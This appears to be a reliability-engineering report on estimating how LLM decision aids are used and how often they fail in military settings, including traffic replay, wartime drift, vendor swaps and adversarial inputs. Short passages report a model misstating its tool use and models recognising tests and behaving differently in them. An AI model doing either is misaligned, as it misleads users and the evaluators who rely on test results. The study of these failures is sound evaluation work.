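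A commander who must approve a plan probably cares most about the failure rate per planning task, which also takes the most work to measure. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tasks without a failure, or 7,500 prompts at 25 per task, and an expert has to judge every finished plan. Testing 300 separate prompts takes far less work, but each prompt after the first in a conversation needs a realistic history. Agents make it hard to avoid testing whole tasks, because one instruction can set off dozens of calls to the model that no user sees.

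### The same request in other words

Input varies within one demand type, and even for one question. The duty officer might write the full sentence, or "nthn rd chgs since yday?", or paste a map reference and a question mark. Zhao separates how often a demand occurs from how often people express it in each form, and argues that a reliability estimate needs both.

Suppose the aid fails on 2% of questions written in full sentences and 12% of questions written in shorthand. Testers who write only full sentences will measure a 2% failure rate. If the night shift uses shorthand for 60% of its questions, its failure rate will be 8%, even if the testers covered the right subjects in the right proportions.

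Sclar and colleagues (2024) found a 76-point gap between formats on LLaMA-2-13B, using prompts that included a few worked examples before the question. They also showed that the choice of format could affect how models compare. The 76-point gap would be a poor guess for the models now on GenAI.mil, because LLaMA-2-13B is old, chatbot users rarely write such prompts, and there is some evidence that later training helps. Zhou and colleagues, in the study that Zhao cites on overlooked errors, found that models adapted to follow instructions gave more stable results across prompts than models without that training. The gap was also the largest case, and Zhao points out that it does not show how often the format causes failures in service. To estimate that, an assessor needs to know which formats people use.

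When assessors use a language model to paraphrase test questions, some paraphrases change the question. At four in the morning, "since yesterday" could mean anything from the last four hours to the last 28, while "in the last 24 hours" has one meaning, so an aid may be right to answer the two differently. Zhao therefore asks for evidence that each variation leaves the set of acceptable answers unchanged, and suggests looking at users' edits and rephrasings or asking users to put a request in their own words.

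Testers who can draw complete demands at random from real use do not need a separate model of wording, because the sample already contains the wordings in the right proportions. Zhao warns against counting the variation twice in that case. Testers who write their own questions must account for wording explicitly. If they know the failure rates for the two forms but not how often officers use each, they can conclude only that the overall rate lies between 2% and 12%.

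### Why a list of permitted uses is not a profile

Armed forces publish rules about how staff may use these systems. The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines based on official orders, allows controlled unclassified information on GenAI.mil but forbids classified material, health records and information that identifies individuals. A project team that must describe its system's intended use may be tempted to copy such a list.

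The list sorts inputs by sensitivity, which has little to do with how hard they are for a model. A travel form and a forty-page logistics plan can both be controlled unclassified information. The announced purposes (planning, policy, logistics and administration) are closer to demand types, but they come without probabilities. Suppose an aid failed on 10% of planning demands, 5% of policy demands, 2% of logistics demands and 1% of administrative ones. Its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, depending on the share of each type. Musa's testers could give fax forwarding the right number of test cases because they knew its share of operations, not just that the service allowed faxes.

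A list of permitted uses also leaves out what people do against the rules. A clerk may paste in a roster with names and medical notes, and the model will still receive it. Permission matters when assigning blame for the result, but a forbidden type of request that occurs once in every 200 still makes up 0.5% of the profile.

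## Estimating a profile from logs, exercises and expert judgement

An assessor who wants probabilities as well as a list of uses can follow a procedure that Musa published in 1993. Its five steps narrow from customers to users, system modes, functions and finally operations. At each step the assessor lists the possibilities and gives each a share of use. Multiplying the shares along one path gives the probability of one kind of operation.

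### Musa's five steps in the intelligence cell

Customers are the organisations that acquire the software. For the cell's aid, they might be the brigades, a divisional headquarters and the intelligence school. Suppose the brigades will send 60% of all demands. The army can forecast such shares fairly well because it decides who gets accounts.

A user group is a set of people who use the software in similar ways. A brigade's cell has duty officers, analysts and clerks. The roster shows how many of each there are, but not how many demands they send. For example, duty officers might send half of the brigade's demands.

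System modes are operating conditions that change how people use the software. The aid might have a normal mode, a training mode with invented reports, and a mode for a broken network link, in which it searches only locally stored documents. An assessor could also treat the night shift, which might account for 40% of the duty officers' demands, as a mode.

Functions are the tasks users want done, described in the users' own terms. If 70% of those night demands are for routine summaries, then routine summaries for brigade duty officers at night make up 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 8.4%, of everything the aid receives.

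Operations are the tasks as the software carries them out. Musa (1999) lists the operations of a call-forwarding service and gives a probability of 0.18 to processing a voice call for a subscriber who has no pager and answers the phone.

The first three steps work almost as well for the aid as for the telephone service, because an army knows its own units, posts and networks. The fourth does not, because the designers of the telephone service decided on its functions before they built it, whereas the aid offers its users a text box. The aid's requirements may mention summaries, archive questions and reconciliations, but the duty officer can also paste in a letter in a foreign language, ask for a spreadsheet formula, or ask whether a bridge will carry a 60-tonne vehicle. Nobody designed those functions, so the assessor can only find out about them once people are using the aid, and the list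 will keep growing as they discover what it can do.

This also undermines the fifth step. In a conventional program, each operation usually runs its own code, so the program can count how often it happens. The aid runs the same code for every request to search the store, assemble the input and send it to the model. Its log will show 200 queries in a week without recording that ten of them were reconciliations. A person or another model has to read and sort the queries, and any sorting mistakes can distort the estimated shares. If the sorter labels 3% of garrison summaries as reconciliations and gets everything else right, the measured share of reconciliations rises from 5% to 7.1%, and the estimated failure probability per demand rises from 2.7% to 3.1%.

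Reconciliation queries, which matter most and which the aid handles badly, are especially hard to sort. An officer who asks for a summary of forty reports may not know that two of them contradict each other. The query looks like a routine summary, and the sorter would have to read all forty reports to see that it is a reconciliation.

An assessor can group unforeseen requests under "everything else" and estimate their share, but the group has no stable failure probability because it mixes unrelated requests, such as those about foreign letters and bridge loads. Zhao advises assessors to divide demands only as finely as the claim requires and the evidence allows. For a customer-support assistant, he suggests dividing them by billing problem, language, customer circumstances and the state of the document search. For the cell, an assessor might divide them by task, the language of the reports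 and the number of records the store holds on the place in question.

Demands also come from sources other than users. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), a slide by Musa, tells assessors to begin with whatever starts each operation, which may be a user, an external system or the system itself. Suppose the aid automatically summarises each patrol report as it arrives, and forty arrive each night. These reports create 280 demands a week, more than the 200 that officers send, and an assessor who interviewed only officers would miss them.

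Engineers had trouble building operational profiles long before language models. Sandfoss and Meyer (1997), in *Input requirements needed to produce an operational profile*, describe building one for an AT&T system that managed network hardware, when they knew little about the work it would support or its environment. They at least had requirements that described the system's purpose, and they used these to derive its operating modes. The survey *Software testing with an operational profile* (2014) still found many open research questions about how to define and develop profiles.

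### Logs, exercises and experts

An assessor can take the shares from three sources, and each has different gaps.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | How secrecy limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Real requests, in real wording and proportions | Units without the aid, and work that has not happened yet | The log is as secret as the documents in it |
| Exercises and wargames | Work that peacetime rarely produces | Real proportions, since planners write the script | Planners may replace real plans and reports with invented ones |
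| Expert estimates | Tasks that nobody has logged | Small everyday requests and unexpected uses | Experts may be unable to explain their numbers |

Logs are the best source for work the unit already does. Zhao warns that they can contain few examples of important tasks and that user feedback is selective. He suggests deliberately oversampling rare demands, as long as the assessor corrects for it. For example, the cell could save every demand that involves a partner force's reports and one in ten of the others, then count each saved demand from the second group ten times.

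Logs also omit requests that users have given up making. If the aid keeps misreading photographs of handwritten reports, officers will stop sending them and read the reports themselves. Few photographs then appear in the log, and the failure rate falls even though the aid has not improved. The resulting estimate is right for those officers but wrong for a newly equipped unit, which has not yet learned what to avoid.

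A developer without a security clearance cannot read a log containing secret reports, and an evaluator with one may still lack access to some of the sources. Staff could sort the log by input category inside the secure network and release only the count for each category. The evaluator could use these counts to calculate each category's share but could not check the sorting.

Exercises help most with work that is rare in garrison. They also make it easier to judge whether the aid's summary is right, because the planners know, for example, whether the bridge in the script is damaged. In real operations the truth may take days to emerge. In exercises, though, the planners also decide how many reports will conflict. Suppose three exercises each produce 1,000 demands, and reconciliations make up 12%, 22% and 41% of them. Chance would move each share by only about two or three percentage points.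 The rest of the spread comes from the scripts, and adding 10,000 demands to one exercise would not reduce it. An assessor learns more about the range of possible shares from several short exercises with different planners than from a single long one.

A wargame, in which players make decisions for the two sides on a map or a computer, usually produces even fewer demands. If a two-day game yields sixty questions for the aid, the assessor can use them to find types missing from the list, but sixty is too few to estimate each type's share reliably.

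Expert estimates take little effort to collect, and are sometimes the only source for an operation that has not started. Experts should give ranges. Suppose they expect reconciliations to make up between 20% and 50% of demands in combat, with the rest split equally between summaries and archive questions. With the failure rates from the earlier example, the failure probability per demand is then between 6.0% and 11.3%. The assessor can report that range to the commander without settling on a single profile.

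Experts are probably least reliable on ordinary use. A retired intelligence officer will remember the night when every report contradicted the last, but forget the many times someone wanted a table reformatted. Long experience of staff work also does not tell an expert which parts of it officers will hand to a language model. Because of secrecy, a planner who has read the war plan may be able to give a figure such as 40% but not explain it, so the evaluator has to take it on trust.

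If the share of reconciliations is 5% in the log and 12% to 41% in the exercises, an assessor should not average the figures, because the log describes garrison use and the exercises describe a guess at combat use. It is better to keep two profiles and state which one each claim uses. Zhao proposes testing any profile by whether it helps to predict results in later operation. Assessors can test a garrison profile this way every month, but they cannot test a combat profile until there is a war.

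### Measuring use on a large scale

AI companies have shown that they can measure how people use a general-purpose model across very large numbers of conversations. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, the most comprehensive data on how groups of people use ChatGPT come from a report that OpenAI published in 2025. The paper also cites Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving system for gathering statistics on the tasks people bring to an AI model. The paper notes that such data resemble operational profiles but leaves deriving profiles from them to later work.

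Armed forces also have plenty of data. By May 2026, GenAI.mil had received more than 57 million prompts. A random sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate the share of a category that makes up 5% of prompts to within about 0.4 percentage points. Getting permission to read the sample and sorting it are harder.

The civilian shares would be of little use to the cell because its officers do different work. The categories may not transfer either. A company that wants to know what people talk about will group conversations by topic, and a topic such as "writing" can include both very easy and very hard requests.

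### Replaying past traffic

An assessor with a log can rerun the logged demands instead of sorting them into categories. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI to predict, before a new model's release, how often it would misbehave. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write a reply to replace the old model's. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the team graded real traffic in the same way and compared the observed rates with the predicted ones.

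The method doesn't need a list of functions or estimated shares, because a random sample of demands tends to contain each type in its true proportion, including types nobody thought of. It is therefore the most direct answer to the problem with Musa's fourth step. It works only for a system that already has users or resembles one that does.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. GPT-5.4 was the model for which the team fixed its predictions before looking at the actual results. On that model, the replay method was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was more accurate in 11 of the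 20 categories. Many of the rates had barely changed, which favours that assumption. Rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the replay method was closer in eight of these.

The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched for something, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

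One objection to replaying a conversation is that it contains the old model's answers. Those answers did distort the predictions for ChatGPT, but even at worst they distorted them less than mismatched software did. An intelligence cell that wants to replay its log should therefore put most of its effort into reproducing the document search, filters and tools as they were when each demand arrived.

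Most of the evidence comes from conversations unlike the cell's. Williams and colleagues used only traffic from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and temporary chats. They also left out every conversation with an attached file, but most of the input to the cell's aid consists of documents.

A second experiment came closer, because it used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, in which the model worked with files and tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another model imitated the tools' responses. The team gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then judged which of two sessions was real. It mistook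 the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The cell would need a copy of its document store as it stood at the time, in place of the copy of the code.

Replayed demands are also less likely than written tests to be recognised as tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When the team asked a model to classify sessions as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the sessions in every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones. The figure for replayed traffic was much closer to the figure for real traffic. Exercises could have the same problem as conventional tests, since staffs often mark exercise messages to stop anyone from mistaking them for real ones, and the aid would read the markings.

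The team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. So a log from another group of users is a poorer substitute but still informative, at least where both groups are chatting with an assistant. An evaluator who cannot see a secret log might try an unclassified one. But the two networks could easily differ more than two sets of ChatGPT users do, and the evaluator could not measure the difference.

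A replay can also be too small to catch a rare failure. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a less demanding kind of replay for agents, in which a new model works through an old investigation using the tool outputs that the old model received. The software compares the two models' observations and inferences at each step, and their verdicts at the end. In the paper's example, an engineer replays 50 saved investigations before an upgrade. This is a good way to detect whether an upgrade changes an agent's behaviour, but it does not yield a failure rate, because the old model's verdict may be wrong and 50 investigations that someone chose to save are not a random sample of the agent's work.

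### An interval for an uncertain share

Small logs give uncertain shares. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk and colleagues adopt a method from the statistician Peter Walley that gives each share a lower and an upper value:

lower value = m / (s + M)

upper value = (m + s) / (s + M)

M is the number of logged demands, m is how many of them are of the type in question, and s is the weight the assessor gives to prior ignorance. The assessor can think of s as a number of extra, unseen demands. The lower value is the result if none of these belong to the type, and the upper value is the result if all of them do.

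Suppose the cell has a log of 200 demands and the assessor sets s to 2. A type that appears four times gets a share between 4/202 and 6/202, or 2.0% to 3.0%. A type that never appears gets 0% to 1.0%. The second result is more useful because a simple count would give the missing type a share of zero and remove it from the estimate. A type that appears 40 times in 2,000 demands gets a narrower interval, 2.0% to 2.1%.

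The intervals show how much each estimate depends on what the assessor assumed before seeing the log. They leave out most of the chance variation in which 200 demands the log contains, so they are too narrow to be read as the range within which the true share probably lies. A standard 95% confidence interval for four demands in 200 runs from about 0.5% to 5%, and a type that never appeared could still have a share of up to 1.5%.

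The difference also affects the failure probability. Suppose the log of 200 garrison demands contains 140 summaries, 50 archive questions and 10 reconciliations. The failure probability per demand is 2.7% if the assessor assigns both imaginary demands to summaries, and 2.9% if both go to reconciliations. The 95% confidence interval for the share of reconciliations, 2.4% to 9.0%, gives a much wider range of failure probabilities, from 2.2% to 3.4%, with the other two types in their logged proportions.

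Even the wider range assumes that the 200 demands are independent, and demands in a week's log often are not. If ten officers sent 20 demands each and the correlation between one officer's demands is 0.2, the effective sample size is only about 42, and a type that never appeared in the log could still make up about 7% of demands.

Neither kind of interval covers the difference between the logged period and other periods of use. The unit in combat had a failure probability of 9.5%, far above the top of both ranges. Likewise, an interval from an exercise log describes only the uncertainty about that exercise, however long the log is. The difference between an exercise and a war has to be estimated from another source, such as the experts' ranges or the spread between different exercises.

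### A profile for several models working together

Tunctürk and colleagues used a declared profile in a small experiment on systems built from several models. Their system looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and lists its official hazard statements, such as a warning that it is toxic if swallowed. One agent finds the web page, the next turns it into images, and the last reads the images and reports the statements. The team tested three models as the last agent, using saved copies of the pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. They ran each model ten times per substance and counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the official statements.

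The team assumed that 20% of demands would be for substances with one hazard statement and 80% for substances with several. They had no usage log, so they did not use the interval formulas here. They also pointed out that a log could not supply these shares directly, because nobody knows how many statements a substance has until someone has looked it up. An assessor would need a feature visible in the request, such as the size of the molecule. The cell has the same difficulty with reports that turn out to conflict.

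| Model | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Failure probability under the declared profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote of the three | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The ranges in the last column come from varying the assumptions made before the test. The team also calculated the vote's failure probability from the three models' separate results and got 3.6% to 6.2%, slightly higher than the range fitted to the votes themselves. Voting protected the system from its weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. If the software that counts the votes failed on 5% of demands, the system would be hardly better than Gemini alone. The vote failed only once, when a Gemini call did not go through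 and one of the two remaining models omitted a statement.

The team then let the share of single-statement substances vary from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%. The calculated range for the vote widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the test results, and the team concluded that further testing would help more than better knowledge of use.

That conclusion depends on the system. The mix mattered little for the vote because its failure probabilities on the two types were only a few points apart. Qwen never failed on single statements but failed on 43% of the others, and applying the same variation to it widens its range from 3.8 to 14.6 points. The cell's aid resembles Qwen in this respect, failing on 1% of summaries and 20% of reconciliations, so knowing how the aid is used would matter more to the cell than the vote's result suggests.

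The experiment also used only nine substances, and the figures in the table treat the ten runs on each substance as independent. When the team counted each substance once, the calculated range for the vote widened to between 4.8% and 40.7%, while the best single model's was 0.4% to 33.5%. These ranges are too wide to show whether voting is better or worse than using GPT-5-mini alone.

Because the last agent always received saved pages, the experiment did not test what happens when one model's output becomes another's input. Tunctürk and colleagues discuss this problem as a matter of design. An early agent may pass on a wrong but well-formed result, and a later one may correct the error, repeat it or turn it into a different error. Having three models do the last step does not help if all three receive the same wrong input.

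The second model's profile therefore depends on how often the first one errs. Suppose one model translates a partner force's reports and another summarises the translations. The second fails on 2% of accurate translations and 90% of inaccurate ones. If the first model mistranslates 4% of reports, the summaries fail 5.5% of the time. Mistranslations account for 3.6 points of that, which would remain even if three models wrote every summary and voted. If engineers install a translator that errs on only 1% of reports, the failure rate falls to 2.9%, although the officers' requests and the summarising model have not changed. Testers who used only human translations would have measured 2% in both cases. To estimate the second model's profile, they need a log of what the first model wrote, and a new log whenever someone replaces that model.

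## How the inputs change after fielding

An estimated profile describes one period of use, and the next may be different. An assessor needs to know whether the shares of use or the failure rates have changed. Four kinds of change are likely once an aid is in service, and the assessor will have different evidence for each.

| What changes | Shares of use | Failure rate on each type | What the assessor can still use |
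|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, such as a move to combat | Can change overnight | Roughly the same for tested types | Old test results, reweighted |
| Users | Drift over months | Roughly the same for tested types | Old test results, reweighted |
| Configuration, such as a new model | The same at first | Unknown until someone retests | The profile and the test demands |
| An opponent's actions | The opponent sets some of them | Up to 100% on the inputs it chooses | Results for demands the opponent cannot reach |

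### From exercises to combat

The best public figures on how use changes in wartime come from the 2026 war with Iran. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of the Maven Smart System rose 89% from one month to the next and unclassified use rose 38%. Peak daily tokens rose 4,425%, to about 45 times their earlier level. If staff had sent more requests of the same kind, tokens would have risen roughly in line with use. The comparison is loose, because it sets one peak day against monthly growth, and "use" could mean logins, people or requests. But the gap is so large that each request probably drew in much more material, or agents made many more calls to the models.

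Stanley (2026), the head of the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that there were four times as many users and that they consumed eight times as much AI data per day. The average user therefore consumed about twice as much as before. Maven already had about 50,000 users in January, and Stanley put the total in May at "over 50 thousand", so the fourfold rise probably refers to active users or to a longer period. None of these figures are broken down by task, so an assessor cannot turn them into a profile.

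Stanley said his office also connected new sources of signals intelligence (intercepted transmissions) and met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. An aid tested on patrol reports could be summarising intercepts a day later. Synchronising targeting went from taking weeks to taking hours, and officers in that much of a hurry probably write shorter questions. If the share of shorthand rose from 20% to 60%, the aid in the earlier example that handles shorthand badly would fail 8% of the time instead of 4%.

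Staff also invented new tasks. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports testimony by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. On the first day of the war, a small team realised that its drones and other aircraft were at risk. It used AI "bots" to convert top-secret intelligence to the secret level and send it to cockpits and ground control stations. The task had taken people 20 to 30 minutes, and the bots did it in two or three seconds. No earlier log or exercise script would have contained the task, because the team devised it that day. Conley did not specify the kind of AI, but a language model could be given the same job. It could leave out a threat or release information that should have stayed top secret. Conley told senators that data indicated the tool had saved many aircraft, which is evidence of its benefit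 but does not show how often it failed.

The mix of inputs can change again during a war. The Arms Control Association counted at least 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. If planners struck most of the air defences early and the industrial targets later, as is often the case in air campaigns, an input profile from the first week would have been out of date by the fifth.

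The best trigger for a new assessment is the deployment order, because an army knows before anyone else that it is sending a unit to war. Monitoring would be too slow for a war that opens like the Iran war, with roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An assessor who has prepared a combat profile in peacetime can apply it when the order arrives. For the intelligence cell's aid, this raises the estimated failure probability from 2.7% to 9.5% before the unit leaves, so the commander can decide which tasks to keep away from the aid.

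Some changes come without an order, for example when a quiet border becomes a busy one. The cell can catch these by counting types of demand. In garrison, a shift of thirty demands contains 1.5 reconciliations on average. If the cell sets an alarm at six reconciliations, ordinary variation will trigger it about once in 300 shifts. If the mix changes to combat proportions, the alarm has a 99% chance of going off in the first shift. Watching for a rise in failures takes much longer. An expert would have to check all 200 of the week's answers, which takes 67 hours, to see failures rise from about five a week to about 19.

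Reconciliations often look like routine summaries, which weakens the alarm. The software can more easily track signs that tend to accompany reconciliations, such as how many reports it retrieves for each question and how many units wrote those reports. These signs are less precise, so the alarm may take several shifts to go off.

### What users learn to ask

The early history of Project Maven shows how much use can change as people get to know a tool. Lawfare recounts that in 2017 special operators in Somalia received its first algorithms, which identified objects in drone video. They found the software useless and disconnected it, so a profile drawn up in the first month would have recorded no use. With help from a contractor, they later learned that it could sometimes help them find people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener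 had seen. More than half of the detections were still wrong, but Maven spread to over 60 sites in 2018.

Staff are also under pressure from above to use AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that staff could not bring a product into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The Pentagon's AI strategy, signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), orders the department's AI office to measure how much people use each AI system and what it does for their missions. Those measurements are to be the main basis for deciding which systems to fund. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

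Pressure to use a decision aid could raise or lower its failure rate. An analyst who pastes in a finished paper to satisfy a rule requiring use gives the aid an easy input, and many such inputs would make it look more reliable. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, described officials promoting GenAI.mil for writing reports to Congress, which is probably much harder.

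The user population is changing too. Maven had about twice as many users in September as in January, so at least half of them were new. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the planned additions for logistics, readiness and budgeting are now in service. According to Defense One, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Each time it replaces a system, it takes over that system's users and their tasks.

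There is some evidence that changes of this kind reduce performance. *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use*, an article by the research group tairc, summarises a 2026 study by Seegmiller and Preum, who trained 81 models on 4.68 million real prompts and compared them across 192 cases in which the prompts came from a different period, user group or region. The average loss of performance was 73%. tairc warns against applying that number to other systems because it depends on the study's data and its definition of loss. The cell's aid uses a general model that nobody trained on one unit's prompts, so it may lose much less. The study is better evidence that groups of users differ measurably in what they ask than of how much performance a particular aid will lose.

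Growing trust makes the problem harder to notice. Kane and Chaudhry point to automation bias, the well-documented tendency of people in human-machine teams to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. They expect fluent recommendations with precise coordinates to encourage it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes a similar risk that people will give up human consideration for speed as AI tools become normal across a force.

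A hypothetical case shows how complaints can fall while failures rise. At first, the cell's officers check half of the aid's answers, and they notice and report every failure among those. The aid fails on 2.7% of 200 weekly demands, so there are 5.4 failures and 2.7 complaints a week. Six months later, the officers trust the aid and bring it more reconciliations. These have grown from 5% to 15% of demands, while summaries have fallen to 60%. The aid now fails on 4.6% of the same 200 weekly demands, or 9.2 a week. But the officers check only a quarter of the answers, so complaints have fallen to 2.3 a week. A headquarters that watched only the complaints would conclude that the aid had improved slightly.

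A random audit avoids this bias but is slow. Suppose an expert checks 20 random answers a week, which takes nearly seven hours. In ten weeks, the expert would find about nine failures in 200 answers at the new failure rate, compared with about five at the old rate. If the cell sets its alarm at ten failures to keep false alarms below 5%, the audit has only a 44% chance of detecting the change.

Counting demand types detects change sooner, provided the cell compares each week with the original profile. If reconciliations grow by half a percentage point a week, from 10 in 200 to 11 and then 12, no week looks much different from the one before. But the 20 reconciliations in the tenth week are more than three standard deviations above the number expected from the original 5%.

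An unusual count does not by itself mean the aid has become less reliable. According to tairc, software can detect that prompts have become longer or different in meaning, but only tests of the task can show whether answers have got worse. If the original test set covers all the types, the assessor can reweight the old results in an afternoon. The assessor needs new tests when a new user group arrives, when officers start sending a type that the tests did not cover, or when demands within a type have become harder.

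### A new model behind the same screen

When engineers replace the model, officers keep asking the same questions, but nobody has measured how often the new model fails on them. The Pentagon has made such replacements routine. In its January strategy, the Department of War ordered its AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, saying it could not work with models that were "months or years old". It also made this a primary criterion for buying models. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a presidential memorandum in June also set a deadline of about a month.

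The models behind Maven have already changed. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company insisted on contract terms against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. An appeals court upheld the decision in September (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The change took months:

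| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March | Stanley expects to need more than a month just to start replacing Claude in operations in Iran | Bloomberg |
| June | A government court filing reveals that US forces used Grok in strikes on Iran, and that it is in use within Maven | Geo News |
| September | The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, puts the move away from Anthropic at about 90% complete on classified systems, and says Maven's part finished months earlier | Vincent |
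| October | The Pentagon has stopped using Claude | Prensa Libre |

The first of these reports is Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The June filing comes from an AFP story carried by Geo News, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). The October news comes from a BBC story carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report.

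The same platform therefore ran models from at least two companies during one war. A failure rate measured with Claude in February would have applied to only part of Maven's work by June and none of it by October.

Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. Users judge speed and readability well but, like the duty officer with the damaged bridge, are poor at noticing omissions.

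A model that is better overall can be worse for a particular unit. In a hypothetical case, a new model halves the failure rate on the two easier types of task but does worse on the hardest one, so a unit that mostly does the hardest type could see more failures.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine summaries | 1% | 0.5% |
| Archive questions | 4% | 2% |
| Reconciling conflicting reports | 20% | 30% |
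| **Failure probability in garrison** | **2.7%** | **2.4%** |
| **Failure probability in combat** | **9.5%** | **12.8%** |

A trial in garrison would favour the upgrade, and the unit would not discover the problem until combat. Zhao cites a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. He also notes that reliability engineers have methods for carrying evidence from one version of a program to the next. The old results can therefore support a starting assumption about the new model, but not a measured failure rate.

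The profile and the test demands remain usable after the change, so a retest mainly takes experts' time. One expert can check 300 answers in 100 hours, within the 30-day deadline, but 3,000 answers would take six experts working full time for the month. The workload also grows with the number of vendors. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that its capacity for evaluation has not kept up. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, each result would be valid for about three months, and checking 300 answers per model would take the cell's testers 3,200 hours a year, more than a year and a half of one expert's work.

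Kane and Chaudhry conclude that the traditional approach of "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete for models that do many tasks and change constantly. There is still some case for fielding new models quickly. If a new model would halve the cell's 2.7% failure rate, a month's delay would mean about 12 avoidable failures.

Running the new model in the background is a reasonable compromise. The new model answers the same demands as the old one, and experts compare the answers before any officer sees them. The cell sends 300 demands in ten or eleven days, and the old model should fail on about eight of them. If the new model fails on 30, the testers will know to keep it out of service, but four failures would not be enough to be confident that it is better, because the difference could be chance. The unit would also have to add reconciliations to the sample, because garrison demands include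 few of them.

Some changes to the configuration are harder to notice than a change of vendor. Zhao includes caching (reusing stored results) and routing (choosing which model or server handles a request) in the configuration, and a supplier might adjust either without telling the cell. To catch such changes, the cell can run 50 fixed demands every night on a frozen copy of the document store and check the answers against known facts. If the old version handled all 50 correctly and a changed version fails on 5% of such demands, the check has a 92% chance of finding at least one bad answer on the first night. It will miss changes that affect only other kinds of demand.

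The assessor should retest the system before any planned change to the model, instructions, tools or search is released, without waiting for a statistical signal, and recheck the shares a few weeks after release. If a new model is much faster, officers will probably send it more work, including work they used to do themselves.

### Inputs that an opponent chooses

An enemy can try to mislead an aid with decoys, false reports or text that it expects the model to read. The enemy can choose the time and place, see what works, and stop or change its approach when the cell adapts, so how often it acted last month is a poor guide to next month. Ordinary input errors occur at fairly stable rates because their causes have nothing to do with the aid. A tired clerk mistypes place names about as often from one month to the next, however well the aid handles misspellings.

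A simple formula gives the size of the possible damage. Let e be the share of demands that the opponent controls and p the ordinary failure probability. If the opponent always succeeds, then

failure probability = (1 − e) × p + e

With p at 2.7% and e at 5%, the result is 0.95 × 2.7% + 5%, or about 7.6%. The table gives results for other values and for an opponent who succeeds only half the time.

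| Share of demands the opponent controls | Failure probability if it always succeeds | If it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 7.4% |
| 33% | 34.8% | 18.3% |

Once the opponent's share of inputs, e, exceeds the ordinary failure rate, p, the opponent's inputs add more to the worst-case total than ordinary failures do, so further work on ordinary failures helps little. With a 5% share, halving p from 2.7% to 1.35% lowers the worst-case total only from 7.6% to 6.3%.

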